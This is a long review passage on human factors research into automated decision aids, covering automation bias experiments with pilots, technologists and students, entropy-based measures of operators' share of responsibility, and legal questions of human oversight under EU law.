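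The lack of practice matters because people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. They acquire this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing whether they worked, and classroom teaching does not replace that practice. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, an aid could look safe for years before its users lost the ability to catch its mistakes.

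An operator who has been running a plant also has a mental picture of its current state. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build that picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly when the automation fails must make decisions without that picture and with very little information.

Woods argued that recognising a bad recommendation takes some expertise, and he was unsure how the user of an expert machine would acquire or keep it. Good explanations might help, but he had seen commercial reasons for leaving them out. Some developers feared that a series of explanations would reveal enough of the program's rules for a competitor to copy it. Others feared that technicians who learned to diagnose faults from the explanations would leave and start competing businesses.

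In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published some evidence that skill can fade quickly. They studied how often experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the video, the doctors found one in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The study did not assign patients at random, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop. The result is also awkward for Woods's remedy, because an AI that marks a spot on a screen leaves the judgement to the doctor, which is closer to giving evidence than a finished answer. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it in searching, the part of the job that the AI had taken over.

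Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She expected operators of the most successful automated systems to need the most training, because they would so rarely have to intervene.

### Pilots who received a route and pilots who drew one

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) looked for the same problems in real use. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, they watched technicians diagnose faults in an electromechanical device with an expert system designed to use them as data gatherers. The technicians needed knowledge and initiative to handle situations beyond the system's competence, fill gaps in its instructions and recover from errors. Observing one system can't show that people would have done better with another, so experiments that vary the design are more informative.

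Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, ran a study with thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each had to decide whether and how to change the route of a flight already in the air. Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a weather map, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

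In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and every pilot went north of it. In the third case, storms were scattered over Texas, and the computer made a poor suggestion because it treated the weather forecast as certain. With its strictest settings, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might well have merged.

| What the computer did | Took its northern route in the first case | Took the poor eastern route in the third case | Worked out routes in more than one general direction in the third case |
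|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in details of sketched routes | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Also found a route on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Also proposed a route at once | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The northern route in the first case was reasonable, but it passed close to the storm. Most of the pilots who had to sketch chose a wider detour. The researchers think this is because sketching made them choose one leg at a time. To pick the next leg, they zoomed in on where the route skirted the storm and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's complete route on the national map and thought it was fine.

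*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, describes the design in the third case as having caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The count was four pilots against one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten even if the two designs were equally likely to mislead people. The difference in the first case is much too large to put down to chance and is the better evidence that a ready-made route changes how pilots think, though it did no harm there.

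The pilots who received a suggestion did not simply obey it. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction before deciding. Several of those who ended up with the poor route had found the better western one but rejected it for a single reason, moderate turbulence near the end. Seeing no other choice, they went back to the computer's route without scrutinizing it in the same way. One of them later told the researchers that he would actually prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" too shallow a label. The pilots kept the computer's suggestion unless another route seemed better, which is a narrower fault than blind trust and perhaps an easier one to correct. The researchers proposed showing the best route in each general direction, or having the computer warn when a route passes close to a developing storm.

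Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, studied 27 airline dispatchers as well as the pilots. They concluded that a recommendation that arrives while people are still assessing a problem affects both how they see the situation and how they judge the alternatives. This matters to anyone who keeps a person "in the loop" as a safeguard, because the person's check is worth less if the recommendation has already influenced it.

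A more recent experiment found a larger difference in decision quality. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, had eight pilots fly a simulated helicopter between targets, avoiding bad weather by the shortest safe path. One display showed only the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The second added a suggested path. The third showed which paths were possible and left the choice to the pilot. The software could handle only paths with a single turn, a limit the researchers kept simple so that pilots would learn it quickly. In situations the software could not handle properly, pilots found the best solution in 6 of 16 cases with the suggested path and in 14 of 16 with each of the other displays.

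In this part of the experiment, the pilots did as well with the plainest display as with the more sophisticated one that showed the possible paths. The experiment also shows that experienced people can do worse with a suggestion than without one. But the researchers chose situations in which the suggestion would be poor, so the result does not show how often such situations come up.

### Criticising the person's answer

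Woods described two ways to inform users without handing them a solution. Designers can build what they know about the work into a graphic display of the problem, or build a critiquing system, in which the person solves the problem first and the program then comments on the solution. If an operator decides to open a relief valve, the program might point out that the tank it empties into is nearly full. It can also warn of a missed step, remind her of information she has not looked at or report a side effect. Such a program only has to recognise some wrong answers, not produce the right one, so it is useful in fields where nobody can write down everything an expert knows.

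The design also avoids much of the bind, because the plan is the user's from the start and she can take one comment and ignore another. She keeps practising, because she has to produce a plan before it can be criticised.

Stephanie Guerlain and her colleagues tested this view in blood banks, where medical technologists have to work out which antibodies in a patient's blood could attack donated red cells. In a pilot study, 32 certified technologists used one of two versions of a program (Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich, 2020). One version completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other monitored the technologists' own analysis and critiqued it. Those whose program completed parts of the analysis made 29 per cent more errors than those whose program critiqued their work. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a separate comparison,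 in which technologists with a critiquing program misdiagnosed fewer of four cases than technologists with no aid. That difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

These results are encouraging, but both come from antibody identification, a task that suits criticism well. It follows fairly strict procedures, so a program can spot a skipped step. Neither experiment includes the most relevant comparison, a group that received a complete and usually correct diagnosis. The first compares criticism with a program that does parts of the job, and the second compares it with no help.

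Designers can get some of the same benefit more easily by showing an ordinary recommendation only after the person has committed to an answer. This stops the recommendation from influencing her first assessment, and researchers often do it to measure how much people change their answers. But when the recommendation appears, she again has to choose between her own answer and the machine's. The master's students in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues all answered first, and they still gave up more than a third of their most confident answers when the AI disagreed.

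Woods had a more basic objection. He called the strategy of solving the problem and then comparing answers redundant, in the engineering sense of a second pump that does the same job as the first. Two identical pumps protect a plant against the random breakdown of one, but not against a flaw in their shared design. Similarly, if the person and the machine look at the same data in the same way, comparing their answers will catch slips but not mistakes they share. He preferred a *diverse* arrangement, in which the two bring different knowledge to the problem. The radiologists who read the same X-rays as the AI were close to the redundant arrangement, but they could also draw on the patient's history.

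### The case for giving the answer

People like recommendations. The helicopter pilots in the study by Friesen and colleagues preferred the display with the suggested path, particularly in the unusual situations where it led them to worse decisions. One of the airline pilots praised the flight-planning system by saying, "It's like delegating responsibility." Woods would have taken that as a warning. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before they saw an AI's advice, such as having them decide first or wait. Participants relied less on wrong advice than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. If a company installs such a design, its staff may look for ways round it.

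Recommendations also save effort and find answers that people miss. In the second flight-planning case, four of the ten pilots who had to sketch went south of a storm into a headwind, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the ten had not looked at the winds. In the Texas case, one sketching pilot flew round the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Another found the poor eastern route by himself, having rejected alternatives one leg at a time without comparing the two directions as wholes. Layton and colleagues concluded that keeping people involved does not by itself prevent bad plans, and that designers have to weigh their own possible errors against those of the user. Doing the work twice also has a drawback, as Ephrath's study showed.

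The value of an operator as a filter depends on how accurate the aid is. Suppose she catches and corrects 80 per cent of the aid's wrong answers but replaces 5 per cent of its right answers with wrong ones. If the aid is right 80 times in 100, she corrects 16 mistakes and introduces 4, so the final decision is right 92 times in 100. If the aid is right 98 times in 100, the same skill and care correct fewer than 2 mistakes and introduce about 5, so the final decision is right only about 95 times in 100, less often than the aid alone. Experiments on the accuracy of person and aid together can test whether real people improve on an accurate aid.

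The argument has limits. An aid's accuracy usually refers to the cases its builders had in mind, while the flight-planning and helicopter experiments concern cases they did not foresee. Someone who rarely sees the aid fail will also find it hard to recognise those unforeseen cases, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. But if an aid is reliable even in those cases, the user of Woods's consultant has little left to do except take the blame. For consistency, responsibility would then have to move along with authority, as it does with the human specialist, which in practice means to the people who built or installed the aid.

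## Two views of who is responsible for an aided decision

Woods's argument implies that responsibility for a nearly perfect aid's decisions should move to the people who built or installed it. Many employers, regulators and courts start from the opposite assumption, the *owner view*, that whoever makes the final decision is fully responsible for it, however much the advice shaped it. Under the *influence view*, a person's responsibility should depend on how much she affected the outcome.

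### Four kinds of responsibility

Part of the dispute comes from the word "responsible". Legal philosophers, including H. L. A. Hart, have distinguished several senses of it, and four matter here. Suppose the reactor operator leaves the valve shut after an alarm and the vessel bursts. She had a *role responsibility* to respond to alarms. Her *causal responsibility* is, as before, her own judgement's share in the outcome. *Legal responsibility*, or liability, concerns whether a court can punish her or make someone pay. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether she deserves blame, which depends on what she knew, what she could have done and how much care she took.

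A person can have one kind of responsibility without the others. An operator who sleeps through her shift has failed in her duty, but if the vessel bursts from a crack that no instrument could have detected, she did not cause the accident. An operator who overrules an alarm for good reasons and turns out to be wrong helped cause the accident but may deserve no blame. Her employer may have to pay the victims even if its managers did nothing wrong.

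The owner view is mainly about duties and liability. The influence view starts from causes, and its supporters argue that causes should count for more when assigning liability and blame.

### The case for a single owner

A machine cannot lose a licence or pay damages, and punishing it would achieve nothing. Even critics of the owner view accept this. Elish, an anthropologist who studies how the public blames operators when automated systems fail, writes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold machines to account in a way that serves justice.

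Making one person clearly responsible for a decision also protects the people it affects. Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. Passengers therefore know who is in charge, and nobody has to work out after an accident how much the autopilot contributed. When nobody is clearly in charge, responsibility can be hard to assign, a difficulty that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. After the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, so many programmers and executives had played a part that it was hard to say who should answer for it.

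If people became less responsible the more they relied on an aid, they would also have an incentive to rely on it completely to escape responsibility. Sheridan worried about this, and *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a review of military command systems by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, quotes his warning against "blissfully trusting the technology" and abandoning responsibility for one's own actions.

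Companies sometimes apply the owner view to people far from the decision. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always resign in such cases. Anti-fraud systems produce so many false alarms that ignoring a warning may have been sensible, even if the warning later proves correct.

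The first two arguments are good reasons for having an owner, but they do not show that the owner should be the person who makes the final decision. A hospital or an airline can answer for an aided decision at least as clearly as a doctor or a pilot can, and is more likely to be able to pay compensation. The usual reason for choosing the operator is that she had the last chance to prevent the harm, but whether that is fair depends on how good her chance was.

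### Rules that put a person in charge

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve what the computer recommends. Douer and Meyer expect such employees to base their decisions largely on the computer's information, and so to add very little even though the organisation formally complies.

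The European Union's AI Act goes further and sets out what a person overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to do. Such systems include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police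 and border authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendments had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as machinery.

Article 14 of the AI Act seems to be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They find no explanation in the drafting history for why it names only this one. They also doubt that the duty concerning awareness of the bias will achieve much. A provider might think it enough to include a notice telling users that people tend to over-rely on computers. The provider controls the design of the screen and the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, training and the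 working environment, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, controls those. The Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but it places the awareness duty on providers.

Enforcement will be difficult too. To show that an overseer relied too much on a system, an inspector needs to know what the right decision would have been, and in matters such as asylum there is often no agreed answer. A single decision that looks biased also proves little. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise describes defining "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a provider who wants to be safe may design a system that constantly expresses doubt about its own output, which would lead overseers to reject good recommendations. This would harm deployers and the people whose cases they decide.

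In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even when the lender formally decides. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions. If the court had accepted this, the woman might have received no explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender could not have. The ruling adopts part of the influence view, because it depends on how much the score affected the result. But the court used this test to identify a party who owed the woman an explanation, which is what supporters of the owner view want.

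### Measuring how much the person adds

Douer and Meyer repeat an example from the debate about autonomous weapons. An operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise a weapon to fire every time a light goes on. A human approves every shot, but the operator has no information except the light, so connecting the light directly to the weapon would have the same result.

The influence view has a precedent in accident law. Under the doctrine of comparative responsibility, a court divides the damages among the parties according to how much each contributed, instead of making one party pay everything because it was more likely than not to have caused the harm. Judges and juries usually estimate these shares with help from expert witnesses. Douer and Meyer wanted to calculate the share of a person who works with a machine.

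Their measure uses *entropy*, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. If a person says yes and no equally often, and nothing else is known, her choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If she always says yes, it has an entropy of 0. Let X be the person's choice, Y the aid's output and H the entropy. The person's share is

share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left about her choice once the aid's output is known, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about her choice and the aid's output together. The formula appears in this form in Douer and Meyer (2018), *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their 2019 paper misprints H(Y) as H(X) in the second expression.

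If the aid's output is yes half the time, and the person follows it equally often whether it is yes or no, her choices also divide evenly. H(X) is then 1, and her share of responsibility equals the uncertainty about her choice that remains once the aid's output is known.

| How often she follows the aid | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
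| 100% | 0 |

If a person follows the advice 90 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, which is 0.47 bits. By this measure the person still has nearly half of the responsibility, but the share falls steeply as agreement approaches 100 per cent.

The same calculation applies to the reactor operator with an independent alarm. Under the earlier assumptions about her gauge and alarm, if she uses her evidence perfectly, she opens the valve after 92 per cent of alarms and fewer than 1 per cent of silences. Her choice has an entropy of 0.64 bits, of which 0.12 remain once the alarm's output is known, so her share of the responsibility is about 0.19, even if she has full authority over the valve and makes every decision with care.

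Douer and Meyer prove that an ideal user's share of responsibility falls as the aid gets better at telling signals from noise, and rises as the user gets better at it, provided that both have the same goals and use separate evidence. In their calculations, the share drops below 20 per cent once the aid is more than twice as sensitive as the user. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a poor aid gives the user little reason to change her mind.

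They also find that the operator's share of responsibility may be the same whether a weapon fires only with the operator's approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the information is the same in both cases. But the calculation leaves out time, and a veto can be of little use if the operator has too little time to decide. The Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003, has both modes. Cummings and her colleagues report that in the automatic mode operators have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, which is too little time to sort out false targets or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

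### Two experiments with an inspection task

To compare the ideal with what people do, Douer and Meyer had 60 students at Tel Aviv University act as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting rectangles shown on a screen. Defective rectangles made up 40 per cent of the total and tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

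For half the students, the lengths overlapped so much that even a perfect judge working without help would have been right only about 69 per cent of the time. For the others, the limit was about 87 per cent. Every student worked with two systems, one right 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. They made 100 decisions with each, and the researchers told them that only the second 50 would count towards their assessment.

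A second experiment tested 30 more students, all with the harder lengths and with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One system used the same threshold as an ideal student would. The other was extremely cautious. It caught 99.6 per cent of defects but also showed red for 65 per cent of good items, so only about half of its red lights were correct.

| Experiment | Student's limit unaided | System | Ideal user's share | Students' average share |
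|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 69% | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 87% | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 87% | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | Accurate, same threshold | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | Accurate, very cautious | 73% | 85% |

The students' shares rose and fell much as the model predicted, with a correlation of 0.98 between the ideal and actual averages. With only six averages, the correlation is evidence that the model ranks the situations well, but not that it gets the size of the share right. When less skilled students used an accurate system with a matching threshold, the model's prediction was off by more than 30 percentage points both times.

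In that situation, the students took on about four times as much responsibility as they should have. They gave the system's verdict too little weight, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The students and the system together performed worse than the system alone, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Taking more responsibility for the decision meant making more mistakes here, though it sounds admirable on the owner view. Douer and Meyer conclude that designers and regulators who want people more involved may have to accept worse results, and should decide case by case whether that is worth it.

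The very cautious system had the opposite effect. It gave much more weight to avoiding missed defects than the students had reason to, so even an ideal user would have had to rely heavily on her own poor judgement. A company can therefore increase its staff's share of the responsibility by making an alarm more sensitive, without giving them better information or more authority.

The participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, and the researchers say that real work may differ. The measure would also be flawed in more realistic experiments, because it counts any departure from the advice as the person's contribution, including careless errors. A student who disagrees with the system one time in ten at random has the same share as one who disagrees equally often for good reasons, and a student who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100 per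 cent.

### What the share leaves out

The measure cannot distinguish agreeing with the alarm from deferring to it. Suppose the reactor alarm runs off the operator's own gauge and sounds at 56 bar, the reading at which she would open the valve without any alarm. If she reads the gauge perfectly, her choice always matches the alarm's, and her share of the responsibility is zero. It would also be zero if she had stopped looking at the gauge and obeyed the alarm, because the measure depends on how predictable the alarm makes her decision, which is the same in both cases. Douer and Meyer describe the share as the person's *unique* contribution, and in that sense zero is correct, since the valve would open without her. But it would also open without the alarm, so the formula gives no reason to credit the alarm rather than the operator. Recording her decision before the alarm sounds would distinguish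 the two cases.

A small causal share also does not necessarily excuse anyone. A doctor who signs every recommendation unread has a share of zero because she neglected her duty to check. If her share determined her blame, that neglect would excuse her, which is the perverse incentive that supporters of the owner view fear. Douer and Meyer measure only causal responsibility and do not claim that it should determine blame. They present the share as one input to legal and design decisions.

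Entropy also depends on how often things happen, not on how much they matter. An operator who follows the aid 99 times in 100 has a share of 0.08, even if the hundredth decision saves the plant. People often keep a human in charge because of such rare cases.

### One ruined tank of milk

A share of responsibility averaged over many decisions may be a poor guide to responsibility for the one that went wrong. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor report that a full tank is empty, and an operator who obeys the alert ruins the milk.

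Each tank empties nearly five times a day, so only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that they could judge correctly nine times in ten whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator thinks a tank is full and the sensor signals that it is empty, the chance that it is full is only about 1 in 440. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and climbing up to inspect an empty one costs about 750 in lost production, so an inspection is worthwhile only if the chance that the tank is full exceeds 13 per cent. The operator should therefore obey every alert, and the researchers calculate his share of the responsibility as zero.

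The researchers then described a particular accident to the factory's staff. An operator obeyed an alert immediately and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled the tank involved half an hour earlier, but was away from the control room. Most of the staff who judged the case held the operator fully responsible. The supervisor did so because the operator could have called him.

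The supervisor had a point that the calculation leaves out. A full tank usually lasts about four hours, so an operator who knew when he had filled it would have had much stronger evidence than an ordinary impression. The calculation also considers only flushing the tank or climbing up to look, and a telephone call costs less than wrongly doing either. But even a call that always settled the question would have saved only a little over one shekel per alert on average, or about 11 shekels when the operator already suspected that the tank was full. It is hard to blame him for not calling unless he had a particular reason for doubt.

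Douer and Meyer acknowledged in 2019 that their measure could not be used to assess a single past event, and in 2023 they proposed two others that could. The first compares the best estimate from all the evidence with two other estimates, one based only on the aid's output and one based only on the person's evidence. The closer the best estimate is to the one based on the person's evidence, the larger her part in forming it. The second rates how reasonable her action was, given the best estimate and how bad each possible mistake would be. The best available action scores 1, and an action with a much worse expected result scores close to 0.

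In their example, one item in five is a signal, and the system flags an item as one. The system's report alone would put the chance of a signal at 72 per cent, and the person's own observation alone would put it at 1 per cent. Together, they give 8 per cent. She rejects the item, and it turns out to be a signal. Her share in forming the estimate was 79 per cent, so she contributed most of the judgement that led to the loss. Her decision still scores 1 for reasonableness, because it was the right one on the evidence she had.

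This is a clear reason not to treat causal share as blame. It also counts against the owner view, since someone who looks only at the outcome would see an operator who ignored a correct warning. The reasonableness score has a flaw, however. It is the ratio of the exponentials of the two expected payoffs, so it depends on the units, and a court would have to agree on a scale before using it. In one of the researchers' close calls, the slightly worse action scores 78 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by ten, as when converting from centimetres to millimetres, would lower that score to about 9 per cent.

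### Operators who take the blame

Elish writes about people who get more blame than their control over events justifies. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly showed how much water was left, and the operators wrongly concluded that there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission on the accident criticised the design of the control room and the attitudes of managers, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

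In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They mistakenly raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

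The third case is closer to the supervisory jobs that automation has created. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the company's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Days later, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

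Elish chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians, perhaps because the story became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She writes about public opinion, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside, although she suspects that one affects the other.

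Her cases also show why influence is hard to measure. The Three Mile Island operators overrode an automatic safety system, so their decision was far from predictable from the machine's output, and by Douer and Meyer's measure their share would be large. Elish thinks they had little control because other people had decided what the instruments would show, which repairs could wait and how to train the staff. Entropy can capture how far a choice departs from the machine's, but not who arranged the circumstances of that choice.

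Safety certification has a similar gap. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, although human factors research has long found that people do badly when they have to take control suddenly. Regulators certify the software and license the pilot but don't certify the handover between them, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

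## Do people accept advice without any doubt?

Douer and Meyer's measure assigns the same share of responsibility to an operator who agrees with an alarm as to one who has stopped looking at her gauge. The difference between the two matters for the claim that people accept advice only when they doubt their own answer or suspect hidden information. If the claim is true, people who know that an aid has no better evidence than they do should never follow it against valid evidence that they can see and read. Testing this requires evidence that the person knows is better than the aid.

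### Missed events and wrong prompts

The research began in flight simulators. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had crews handle an engine shutdown with a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones, and also compared working from a checklist with working from memory. Their results suggested that crews look for less information when they work from memory, or when the checklist encourages them to rely on it instead of the instruments to know the aircraft's state. Crews working from memory aren't relying on a machine, so routine itself seems to be part of the problem.

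Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, then tested pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They defined the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and looked for two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the reactor alarm does not sound while the gauge climbs to 60 bar and the operator does nothing. A *commission error* is following a wrong prompt without checking it against other evidence, or despite that evidence, as when the alarm sounds at a normal reading and she opens the valve without looking at the gauge.

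A pilot in a real cockpit can reasonably doubt an instrument. Linda Skitka removed that reason for doubt in a laboratory task described in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed landmarks on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. In a little over an hour, the aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another 6.

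Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong prompts, although they all remembered afterwards that the gauges were always accurate. Self-doubt is a poor explanation, because students without the aid noticed almost all of the critical events, so the display was not hard to read. The students are also unlikely to have thought the aid had better information, because it could not improve on a perfect gauge. Overrating the aid does not explain their behaviour either, because they guessed that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94.

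Their opinions of the aid were still related to their errors. Students who thought it had given more bad instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), although the report's text describes the opposite relationship. Those who felt the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more (0.66). But the students answered these questions at the end, so some may have lowered their opinion of the aid because they had caught its mistakes.

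Relying on the aid was reasonable overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who did not. A student who followed every instruction would have scored 88. The aid helped with the ordinary events but did harm on the twelve where it failed. Students could have avoided that harm by glancing at the gauges every time.

Telling people to check the gauges did little to reduce errors. In Skitka's second study, 144 students did a shorter version of the task alone or in pairs. Those working with a partner made as many errors as those working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to every prompt made no difference. Students told in training that they could check the prompts followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average. Students told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Only explaining the two kinds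 of error clearly reduced the average, to 2.59, and it had no effect on omission errors.

### Did they look?

A person can make a commission error either by not looking at the gauge or by looking at it and siding with the aid. Only the second involves judging the evidence. To tell them apart, Skitka wrote scenarios that showed people both sources at once. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, and the gauges showed that the second engine was failing. Each student made 18 choices, across which Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges from 50 to 90 per cent, and whether the nearest airport was close by or far away.

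On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the students' average score was 0.01. They generally chose whichever source was more reliable and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Some students leaned one way or the other, and the most common scores were a third of the way from 0 to each end.

Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, also showed no general preference for the computer, but in these one source recommended action and the other did not. In the reactor scenario, students chose a shutdown 68 per cent of the time when only the computer recommended it, and 69 per cent of the time when only the gauges indicated it. Skitka calls this tendency to follow the source that recommends action a bias towards action. It may be partly sensible. Suppose that overheating and normal running are equally likely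 beforehand, and that a source that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates overheating while one that is right 90 per cent of the time does not. The odds of overheating are then 4 to 9, or a 31 per cent chance, which is ample reason to shut down a reactor that might release radiation.

A preference for action may also explain some of the commission errors in the flying task, because the aid always prompted students to press something. It can't explain the omission errors, in which students did nothing.

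Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors mostly fail to check. Her scenarios support this only indirectly, since the students made their choices on paper, with no other work to do and nothing to lose. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured checking directly in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault. To check the diagnosis, students had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds, so the computer recorded every reading they opened. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to confirm.

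In the first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid. Each version gave 18 correct diagnoses during the experiment and then a wrong one. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

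In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened all the necessary readings | 11 | 5 |
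| Had opened them all and could report what they showed | not asked | 1 |

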